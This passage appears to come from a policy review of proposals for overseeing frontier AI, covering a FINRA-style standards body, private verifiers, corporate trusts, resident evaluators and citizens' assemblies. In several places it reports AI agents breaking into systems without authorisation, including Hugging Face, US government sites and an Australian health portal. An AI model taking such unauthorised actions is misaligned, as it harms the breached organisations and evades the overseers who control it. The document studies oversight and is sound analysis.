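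At first, labs would voluntarily share their models for review up to 30 days before release. The Standards Body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on tests for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological threats. It would also test whether AI agents try to get round their safeguards or deceive people. Labs would help design the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so nobody could train a model to pass them. It might revise the tests every three months.

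Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", a lab would have to pass it before deploying a Frontier-class model in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or what legal route would make them compulsory. Compulsory testing would probably need an act of Congress, since Trump's June order rules out mandatory licensing. The essay mentions no appeal for a lab that fails, though a body closely modelled on FINRA would provide one.

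The most far-reaching part of the plan is a single clause about "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". Hassabis does not specify who would make that judgement. Semafor takes him to mean the Standards Body (*DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight*, 2026), but it is unclear whether the supervising agency would have to agree or whether a lab could refuse. As long as membership was voluntary, a lab that ignored the slowdown could overtake those that complied. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) notes that coordinated slowdowns also raise questions about competition. Rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel, so labs would want the government to order the slowdown, or at least to approve it publicly.

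### The White House plan

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, reprinted in Claims Journal, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop it, and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, was reviewing it. The new body would report to the SEC. Officials wanted to satisfy both banks that feared AI-driven cyberattacks and AI companies that were tired of improvised decisions like those in June. Hassabis's version won praise from the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX. Trump had not seen the White House plan, and officials had not settled how to test models, who would pay, or what the SEC would do about AI companies that were not publicly traded.

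In August officials circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models. By the end of the month it had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. At about the same time, Hess (2026) reported in *US still pinning down AI approach* that the White House was also considering a ban on Chinese open models, so it was reluctant to create a new body but did not oppose all restrictions.

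On 14 September Trump rejected any new guardrails, writing that AI needed only "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He argued that fears about AI's dangers were a hoax, that regulation could drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and that China would benefit (Schwartz, 2026, *Trump Says AI Doesn’t Need More Guardrails*). It was his third attack on calls for AI safety rules in three days, according to Scribner (2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*).

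The argument about bankruptcy applies poorly to Hassabis's plan, because the companies that would have to pay for the body are asking for it, and a review of up to 30 days is a short delay. Trump wondered why they wanted regulation. One possible reason is that costly rules favor established companies. The argument about China is stronger, because Chinese developers would have to pass the tests to sell in the United States but could release models elsewhere without them. Trump's claim of a hoax is hard to reconcile with his administration's decision in June to force two models offline on safety grounds.

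Hassabis had hoped the body would be operating by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks of the year left, the White House has not published an order to create it.

### Five unresolved questions

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy give the most detailed critique in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. They call a body modelled on FINRA a reasonable answer to a real problem, but list five questions that the proposals leave unresolved: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

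They worry that the body would not be independent because companies would fund the people who judge them, as banks paid the credit-rating agencies that gave high marks to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis. To address this, Hassabis proposes a board with an independent majority and tests that the labs cannot see in advance. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a board's composition is enough, since its public members can develop conflicts of interest over time.

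Secret tests would not prevent a subtler kind of capture, in which companies influence where the Standards Body sets the pass mark. In the earlier example, society's threshold was a 1% risk and the company's was nearly 5%. If the companies persuade the body to set the pass mark at 5%, a model with a 3% risk passes. The testers have estimated the risk correctly and nobody has lied, but the companies have in effect made the policy decision.

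To prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work into three parts. One group, which would take no money from AI companies, would write the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The companies would instead pay for infrastructure, the shared testing tools that make different evaluators' results comparable, perhaps through the engineering body MLCommons. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. For example, RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, might partner with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which defends civil rights.

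This is a better safeguard than a few extra independent seats, but it depends on finding neutral money. If the government supplies it, a president can cut it off. If philanthropists do, critics will ask about their investments, as they did about the UN panel's donors. The evaluations also need funding, and Nguyen and colleagues want multiyear financial commitments from the companies. Company money might therefore still reach the testers, although no company could withdraw it after a bad result.

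Their second question, about national security, has no close parallel in FINRA's work. An evaluator who finds that a model can disable a power grid has learned something useful to a foreign army, unlike an examiner who finds that a broker has cheated customers. A body with early access to every lab's models would therefore attract spies. It might lose its independence if the intelligence agencies controlled it to protect its secrets, but dangerous abilities might go unexamined if the agencies stayed away.

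Hassabis would have the body work with federal agencies on these tests. Nguyen and colleagues add rules for who sees the results. The public would get an unclassified rating, the lab a confidential report, and cleared officials the details of any dangerous ability. A small group of cleared intelligence staff would advise on threats without writing the tests. Nguyen and colleagues want these tiers of access in place before the first sensitive finding, because secrecy tends to spread when nobody has defined its limits. Outsiders would still be unable to tell whether a model had passed comfortably or only just, unless the public rating included a margin and its uncertainty.

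Legitimacy is the third question. Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may be reluctant to accept an American body, funded by American companies, as the judge of AI safety. They have had more reason for doubt since June, when an American order cut off their citizens' access to Fable 5. Hassabis replies that a US scheme could be a starting point for shared international standards, and he briefed European officials before publishing his proposal. Nguyen and colleagues would give allied governments and public-interest groups seats from the start. They would also protect funding for tests of privacy and other rights, because a body that studied only the dangers that worry companies and security agencies would not earn the public's trust. However, foreign members might have to leave the room when the most serious findings came up, so including them partly conflicts with the need for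 secrecy.

The fourth question is how the body would get access to models and skilled staff. Today each company decides what to show evaluators, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. Nguyen and colleagues would tie companies' funding to guaranteed access, including access to internal models that the public never uses. Hassabis's review covers models about to be released, so it might have missed the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. To build a skilled staff, the Council on Foreign Relations proposal includes stable careers, scholarships in return for public service, and conflict-of-interest rules that stop evaluators from treating the job as a route into an AI company.

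Measurement is the hardest of the five to fix by redesigning the institution, because there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Benchmarks stop being informative once most models do well on them, published results often omit their uncertainty, and a certificate can be out of date as soon as the developer changes the model. Hassabis proposes revising the tests often and keeping them voluntary until they work. That is sensible, but a company could still advertise a voluntary pass as proof of safety long before the tests were reliable enough to support that claim.

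Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a company's safety processes and continuous monitoring, and say plainly that early evaluations are provisional. This would avoid false precision. But a company can follow a good process and still build a dangerous model, so a policy body deciding on a particular release would need at least a rough estimate of *p* for that model.

### An accounting standard for AI

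In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) starts from the president's power to fire federal officials. Gadinis says that the standards body would report to a Treasury official under the Treasury's version of the plan, and to the SEC under the July version. The president could dismiss the supervisor in either case, so a president who called safety fears a hoax could have every strict rule vetoed.

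Gadinis proposes an independent written standard for what frontier labs must do, and auditors to verify that each lab complies. He argues that the labs already have safety frameworks and review procedures but lack an outsider to check that they follow them. His model is accounting. In 1973 the profession's own bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for a quarter of a century it operated somewhat like a club. Then the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. From 2001 the members of the board that replaced it worked full time, gave up their links to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over who joined the board, but no power over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

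A private board sets accounting standards in the United States, but NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes that the SEC keeps an important role in recognising them, so the board relies on a public agency for its authority. Congress also created a separate board to oversee auditors, and the Trump administration gave it new leadership in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). A president can therefore change who leads the board that inspects auditors, even where he can't easily rewrite the accounting standards.

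The international board is better protected because no single government controls the veto over its members. But the accountants took 28 years to separate their standard-setters from the industry, and only after the SEC pressed them. An AI standards board that began as a club could do much of its most important work before anyone reformed it. AI auditing also lacks the broad agreement that accountants have about what a company's books should show, so an AI auditor could confirm that a lab had run every required test without knowing whether those were the right tests.

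### Licensed private verifiers

Several states have begun to build a corps of auditors without waiting for a single standard. Their laws rely on independent verification organisations, which are private testers approved by a government. Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, explains the theory in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*. Private verifiers would measure what models can do, following standards set by Congress or regulators, and report to CAISI. Governments would decide how to respond. Verifiers would compete to find better tests, and would lose their accreditation if they lost their independence. If their findings were public, Congress and the states could act on them even when the White House preferred not to.

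California's SB 813 began as such a plan but shrank on the way to becoming law, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In the first version, the state's attorney general would have licensed private organisations, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from those that fell short. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later version replaced the attorney general with a new state commission and dropped the presumption, and the final version dropped the commission too.

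Governor Gavin Newsom signed that version on 9 September. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for approving verifiers and procedures for suspending them. Developers do not have to use a verifier. A verifier may charge the company it assesses market rates if the payment does not depend on the result. In a lawsuit, an audit is relevant but not conclusive. CIO Dive reports that a companion law sets up a state register of AI auditors.

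Removing the legal protection made the law safer for injured people but took away developers' main reason to volunteer. It also removed a temptation for verifiers to be lenient, since leniency can attract developers when they choose their own verifier and a certificate helps them greatly in court. The voluntary scheme will be useful mainly if insurers, customers or other laws start to require audits.

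Illinois went further in late July, when its governor signed the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, as Wilf-Townsend notes. Connecticut has a pilot programme for approved verifiers. Freedman reports that Virginia has also passed a bill and that a bipartisan draft in Congress names such organisations.

The table compares who would do the work and who would pay under each design.

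| Design | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | FINRA, subject to the SEC | FINRA's examiners | Brokerage firms |
| Hassabis | The Standards Body | The body, with federal agencies, national laboratories and outside auditors | Mostly AI companies |
| Nguyen and colleagues | A group free of industry money | Public-interest institutions | Neutral funders for the standard; AI companies for shared tools |
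| Gadinis | An independent board | Outside auditors | On the accounting model, a foundation pays the board |
| California's SB 813 | The state sets criteria for verifiers, which propose their own methods | Approved private verifiers | The company under assessment may pay |

### Can a private body hold public power?

Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which generally opposes regulation, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires people with real executive power to take office through a process that involves Congress, such as Senate confirmation. FINRA's officials write rules and enforce federal law without being appointed this way. The foundation has made this argument in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. If the courts accept it, an AI body with the same structure would probably be unconstitutional too.

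Freedman replies that verifiers would only measure, as financial auditors and product-safety laboratories do, and would leave every coercive choice to the government. That answer works for SB 813, which doesn't require anyone to hire a verifier, but less well for Hassabis's Standards Body once passing its tests becomes a condition of sale, because failing a model would then amount to banning it. The body could reduce the risk by sending its finding to a federal agency, which would issue the ban, but the agency's head would again be someone the president could fire.

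A reader of Freedman's article objected that nothing would make an administration honour a measurement it disliked. The Commerce Department would hardly have waited in June for private verifiers to agree. Wilf-Townsend accepts that the government will keep its own national security reviews, but he expects routine testing by independent experts to leave fewer openings for political abuse. He also expects it to give the public better information than undisclosed government evidence and a company's self-interested reply.

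## Boards, trusts and outside evaluators within AI companies

Regulators, treaty inspectors and private auditors have to ask a company to show them what its own staff can already see. Some people therefore want the main check on frontier AI to be inside the developer. It could be a board or trust with power over the company's leaders, or a team of outsiders who work on site with the same access as employees.

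### The case for checking from inside

Much of what makes a model dangerous is settled long before anyone proposes to release it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier decisions include which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. A body that examines only finished models does not see these decisions being made. Even a check just before release would have come too late to stop the agents that hacked Hugging Face.

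An insider can also act sooner. A board can meet on the day a problem appears, while the EU's AI Office has to send questions and wait for answers. And a company can set up an internal check without a new law, which matters in the United States while the president opposes one.

Resident evaluators may see nearly everything and still have no power to stop a problem. Boards and trusts formally have that power, but they see mostly what executives bring them.

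### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. In 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, that lets them elect a gradually increasing number of directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Since February 2026 they have had the right to elect four of the seven directors.

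Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes how the company now divides control. A single Class F share, held by a company that belongs to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects three of the directors. Public shareholders split the other 49.9% of that vote, so they cannot outvote the founders in it. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, but their shares carry no general vote.

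The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals, and Anthropic says they have no financial stake in the company. One of the five seats was empty at the time of the share sale. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names the other four trustees: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

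The trust's main power is to elect and remove its directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the same document gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release, they would have to persuade their directors to vote against it, or replace them with people who would. That could work in a dispute that lasts months, but is unlikely to stop a release that is only days away.

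The trust has not always held its board majority. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October, after a resignation in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the charter let Amodei, as chief executive, break a tie. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

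It is less clear who can change these rules. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued earlier that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust under terms that Anthropic had not published. The trust agreement was still not public in early October, according to loops, who found nothing in the charter that let other shareholders override the trust. Loops concluded that any such mechanism must be in the agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the registration statement as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which vote only on certain limited matters.

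The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them in their joint company, while the trust's share never expires. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. There appears to be no public case of the trust or its directors blocking a decision.

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

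In November 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI used their greatest power and fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). The board then reinstated Altman, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats.

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, on terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove every director of the business. On paper, this is more control than Anthropic's trust has. But at the time, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business, so the directors were largely supervising themselves.

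The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Under the agreed terms, the committee can demand safety measures, up to halting a release, even when a model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety questions, the directors of the business must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

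Of the two companies, OpenAI has the more specific safeguard, because its terms identify a body that can stop the release of a particular model. It is not publicly known whether the committee has ever used this power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could request delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. A power to halt releases also does little about a model that escapes during testing. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, cites a New York Times report that employees warned management about inadequate monitoring of new models during tests, months before the Hugging Face incident. Managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. It isn't known whether the warning reached the committee.

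### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that the industry must improve frontier models more slowly. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to giving third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Altman agreed and made the same commitment for OpenAI, and that Hassabis called the direction right but said the details still needed work. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic does not promise to slow down by itself. He reads its registration statement as saying that pacing has to happen across the industry.

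Permanent access would help evaluators. Today they typically get a finished or nearly finished model for a short time. An evaluator who worked in the building could follow a model through training and ask about anything odd, such as the unauthorised traffic that OpenAI's engineers noticed in May.

Amodei points to bank supervision as his model, and Rosenbacke's group uses the comparison against him. A bank can't stop paying its supervisor after a disagreement. The supervisor can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, in steps everyone knows in advance, and can ultimately take measures such as freezing a product or blocking a dividend. An evaluator with only a desk and a right to publish has neither this independence nor these powers. Even publication can be contested, as Byrne's complaint about Anthropic's redactions showed.

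Rosenbacke and colleagues would turn the evaluator into a supervisor by contract. An unresolved concern would go to a named senior person, then to the company's board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could stop a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computation
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
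- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers test them

The last of these is the most useful addition because it covers the kind of failure that release checks miss. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and Rosenbacke's group accepts that the arrangement would eventually need a law. A power to stop also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about it for years, but never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

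### The White House commitment of 29 September

Two weeks after rejecting new guardrails, President Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the leaders of several technology companies. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Under the commitment, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether the models pursue the goals their developers intended. They should give a team enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems. They should also hire outside auditors and have an independent board-level committee review the reports.

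That committee is less independent than it sounds. Görgen reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the committee is each company's board of directors. Zuckerberg chairs Meta's board, so an auditor who found fault with his decisions would report to a body he leads.

No public authority receives the reports, and the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, spoke of consequences for companies that break it but did not specify them. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, but he named no members, set no timetable and gave it no powers.

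Zuckerberg described the pact as a start, and some outsiders agree. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions open. Critics can at least check whether companies comply, because a signatory that has no outside auditor a year from now will have broken a public promise. But the pact gives nobody outside the companies a right to see the auditor's findings.

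The companies may themselves create an outside body to receive incident reports. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to design a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Among other things, it would define how companies report incidents. Altman told his employees that the companies would have to build it without the government.

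### Three questions for each company

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three questions that any developer should answer publicly. Who inside the company can block a decision, and who is accountable for approving it? Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

They set a standard for the answers that is deliberately hard to meet. Each answer must contain a named person, a date and a number that someone else can measure. It must also identify a stopping mechanism that has been used or tested, or admit that it has not been. Descriptions of a process don't count. The table applies the questions to the two companies with the most elaborate structures.

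| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who inside can say no? | The board; the trust can replace four of its seven members | The Safety and Security Committee, for releases; the foundation can replace the whole board |
| Is there a public case of a stop? | None known | The committee's chair would not say |
| Who outside checks, and with what power? | Resident evaluators, once in place, with no announced power to stop anything | The same, plus two attorneys general who oversee the terms of the restructuring |
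| What if building outpaces checking? | No published comparison of the two speeds | No published comparison; one known delay of about two months |

On the first question, OpenAI can give a name and a date, but no number and no evidence that a stop has been tested. Anthropic has also said who decides. The 2024 version of its scaling policy, which sets safety measures for increasingly capable models, gave the final decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", at the time Jared Kaplan. Both are co-founders, so they had a great deal to gain from saying yes.

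Neither company does well on the second. Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything. Regulators such as the European Commission have that power over models on their markets, but no company offered it to them. A company can bind itself to an outside body, as Meta did when it let its Oversight Board overrule it on individual posts.

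Less is on record about the other developers. Google, Meta and xAI have signed the White House commitment, which would create a board committee and an auditor but give no outsider a veto. Microsoft has published a draft code under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown, but the code does not specify who may correct them or shut them down.

Rosenbacke's group wants every developer to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team with full access took to check it. Suppose a company finishes a model every three months and one team needs four months to review each. The first review would end four months after its model was finished, the second five months after, and the third six. A second team would stop the delay from growing, but each review would still end a month after the next model was finished.

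Rosenbacke and colleagues don't treat any ratio of the two durations as a safety limit, because a short review can be better than a long one. They worry about "review debt", the unresolved findings about one model that a company carries over to the next. They want each company to state in advance which checks it must complete before taking the next step. The OpenAI incident provides one real measurement. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. One delay is weak evidence of the usual gap, but this one occurred inside a company with full access to its own systems.

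### Commercial pressure

The main objection to internal checks is that they fail when they become expensive. OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Sam Altman in 2023, but it backed down because the staff could leave and take the company's value with them. Anthropic's structure protects its leaders from impatient shareholders, but the company still has to meet its financial commitments. Zinner puts its contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after 30 September. A long pause would make those payments much harder to meet. Mowshowitz adds that the registration statement presents using AI to build better AI as central to the business, and says Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it.

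AI companies have found it easier to make safety promises when less depended on them. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Anthropic's first scaling policy, written in 2023 when the company was worth about $4 billion, required it to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Trustees with no financial stake should resist pressure to break such promises better than executives do, because they have no reason to accept the 5% risk in the earlier example when society would accept only 1%. But they can apply the stricter threshold only if somebody tells them the risk estimate in time and their directors are willing to act on it.

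Investors sometimes make the opposite complaint, that independent overseers have too much power. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, whose owner, Unilever, could not easily remove the ice-cream maker's independent directors. Seven American states withdrew pension investments worth almost $1 billion from Unilever. The complaint is a fair warning about any body that appoints its own members, as Anthropic's trust does. Letting a court or a public official remove trustees for misconduct would address this concern better than letting founders and staff overrule them.

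Defenders of internal checks reply that outsiders can't see enough in time. The evidence partly supports them. Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have made that search, but Anthropic made it only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident.

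OpenAI's record weakens the defenders' case further. Its agents also accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the SEC. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions, and Görgen reports that OpenAI hadn't noticed them. In August, OpenAI learned that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, but it didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, through a public mailbox.

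More access for evaluators would help with the first failure, but the second calls for a duty to tell someone outside the company. The EU requires developers to report serious incidents, but the company decides which incidents count as serious. A resident evaluator who had to report directly to a regulator within a few days would be harder to keep quiet. The commitment signed at the White House includes no such requirement.

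## Giving the public and affected communities a say

Every governing body needs some idea of how much risk from AI is acceptable. In most of the designs above, officials, treaty inspectors, auditors or trustees would decide this, and the people who would suffer the harm would have little say. Advocates of public participation think those people have a better claim to decide than any expert.

### Who should set the acceptable risk

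AI experts can estimate *p*, the chance that a model is dangerous, but knowing how neural networks work gives them no special authority on whether a 3% chance is too high. Similarly, a surgeon can tell a patient that an operation carries a 2% chance of a stroke, but the patient decides whether to have it. Companies have even less claim than experts to decide what risk is acceptable, because they bear only part of the harm.

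Surgery is a poor comparison when it comes to consent, because each patient can accept or refuse an operation individually. A model that can break into hospital software endangers every patient whose hospital runs that software, so the people at risk have to reach a single decision together. Elected governments exist to make such decisions, but they may not be enough, because few voters choose a government for its AI policy and people abroad can't vote for it at all.

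So far hardly anyone has asked the public what level of risk from AI is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that Google DeepMind had done so, and scored the company 10% on that criterion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to define acceptable risk as an unsolved problem and names affected members of the public among those who should work on it. Yet it names only developers, researchers and safety specialists for the closely related problem of how to trade off competing aims when deciding whether to deploy a model, even though the public's values matter most in that decision.

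Opinion polls provide some evidence of what the public wants. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls. Their questions differed, but in each, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. These polls can't establish how much risk the public would accept. Someone who wants AI to slow down might still accept a 3% risk after hearing which medicines a delay would hold up, or might refuse a 1% risk after hearing what an attack on a power grid would do.

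### From a written submission to a vote

In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein described public participation as a ladder, with officials informing or consulting people on the lower rungs and people making the decisions at the top. Most participation in AI only informs or consults people, according to Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) in *Between Niti and Nyaya*. Bodies that govern frontier AI can give people four degrees of influence: they can be consulted, hold an advisory seat, vote on a board, or be chosen by lot to decide.

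During six months of preparation for its July meeting, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance received more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, civil society groups and individuals in every UN region (United Nations, 2026). This kind of consultation is inexpensive and can reveal problems that no official had thought of. But contributors have no control over what happens to their arguments. If one official spent 20 minutes on each submission, reading them all would take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Somebody has to summarise them, and the summary is more likely to include a point made by 40 companies than one made by a single village. Organisers could reduce this risk by publishing the main arguments they rejected, with reasons.

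Someone who sits on an advisory body can at least follow up on their advice. Under Article 67 of the EU's AI Act, the Advisory Forum's members come from industry, start-ups, small businesses, civil society and academia, and the Commission must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. Members serve for two years, which the Commission can extend to four. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and three European standards organisations have permanent seats.

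The forum meets at least twice a year, elects two co-chairs and publishes an annual report. It writes opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them. The Commission must consult it before asking the standards organisations to write technical standards for AI, but doesn't have to follow its advice. Unlike the scientific panel, the forum can't send the AI Office a qualified alert. Members need recognised expertise in AI, so a patient or a warehouse worker will normally have to rely on an organisation to speak for them.

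Some proposals would give outsiders seats in the governing body, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want for the American standards body. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, take up the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras's idea of giving workers a role in company decisions. How much influence such seats give depends on the voting rule. On an eleven-member board that decides by simple majority, two members from affected communities can change the result only when the other nine split five to four. Ferreras's design avoids this by giving a company two chambers, one for investors and one for workers, and requiring a majority in each. The same rule on an AI board would give affected communities a veto, which is why companies and governments would resist it.

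Choosing members by lot goes further, because they owe their seats to no organisation and can make up the whole body. In one version, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas would replace OpenAI's appointed directors with a citizens' assembly selected from all over the world, or add the assembly to the existing board. Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy, published their proposal. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a People's AI Constitution Council for the documents that set out how models should behave, but leaves its details open.

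### Landemore's assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore, who teaches at Yale, has argued for several years that citizens chosen by lottery should have a role in governing AI. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) proposed a global assembly alongside local ones. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, is the latest version of the argument. It appeared on 23 September, eleven days after Dario Amodei called for slower progress in frontier AI.

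Landemore and Tang think that AI companies and governments are in a stag hunt, a situation from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if any of them leaves to catch a hare, the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a hare, so he leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay. Here the stag is a pace of development slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

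Suppose, for illustration, that two laboratories each get a payoff of 4 if both slow down. A laboratory that races gets 3 whatever the other does, and one that slows down alone gets 0. If a laboratory believes that its rival will slow down with probability *q*, its expected payoff from slowing down is 4*q*, so it will slow down only if *q* is above 3/4. If it puts that probability at 60%, it races, even though it would prefer that both slow down. Anything that raised its confidence to 80% would lead it to slow down, without any punishment.

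According to Landemore and Tang, that confidence requires a way to verify what each company is doing and a witness whom all sides believe. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do the verifying. But the companies engage those evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, so rival companies have little reason to feel reassured, and rival governments have even less. The assembly is supposed to be the witness all sides believe. It would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both the companies and national governments. Evaluators would supply the technical assessment, and citizens would judge what pace is acceptable.

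Landemore's August essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, describes how to organise a global process in three tiers. It addresses a broader question, what AI is for and what it should never do, but the same process could be used to decide on pace.

1. AI companies would ask their users, through their chatbots, what they want from the technology. AI models would combine the answers into a draft within months, showing where regions disagree.
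2. People from around the world would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct it.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

The United Nations would convene the global assembly so that companies would not end up controlling a process they started. This is in tension with the September essay's demand for independence from national governments, since governments run the UN. A secretariat with its own staff and several years' funding in advance would help protect the assembly's independence.

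Choosing members by lottery is also complicated because people can decline. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) explains that organisers draw members from a pool of volunteers and try to match the population on characteristics such as age, sex and region, but some of those picked then drop out on or around the first day. The paper proposes an algorithm that accounts for likely dropouts when picking the original group. The algorithm can't correct for every way in which volunteers differ from people who ignored the invitation.

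The first tier has a more serious version of this problem. OpenAI alone has more than a billion monthly users, but AI can harm people who have never used a chatbot. The companies would also run the consultation on their own regulation. Landemore accepts that the result would have limited legitimacy, and cites an *Economist* investigation that found the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. She would use several models to create a record of where they disagree, and let the slower tiers overrule the models. But if the technology moved as quickly as she fears, the fast draft would be the only one available.

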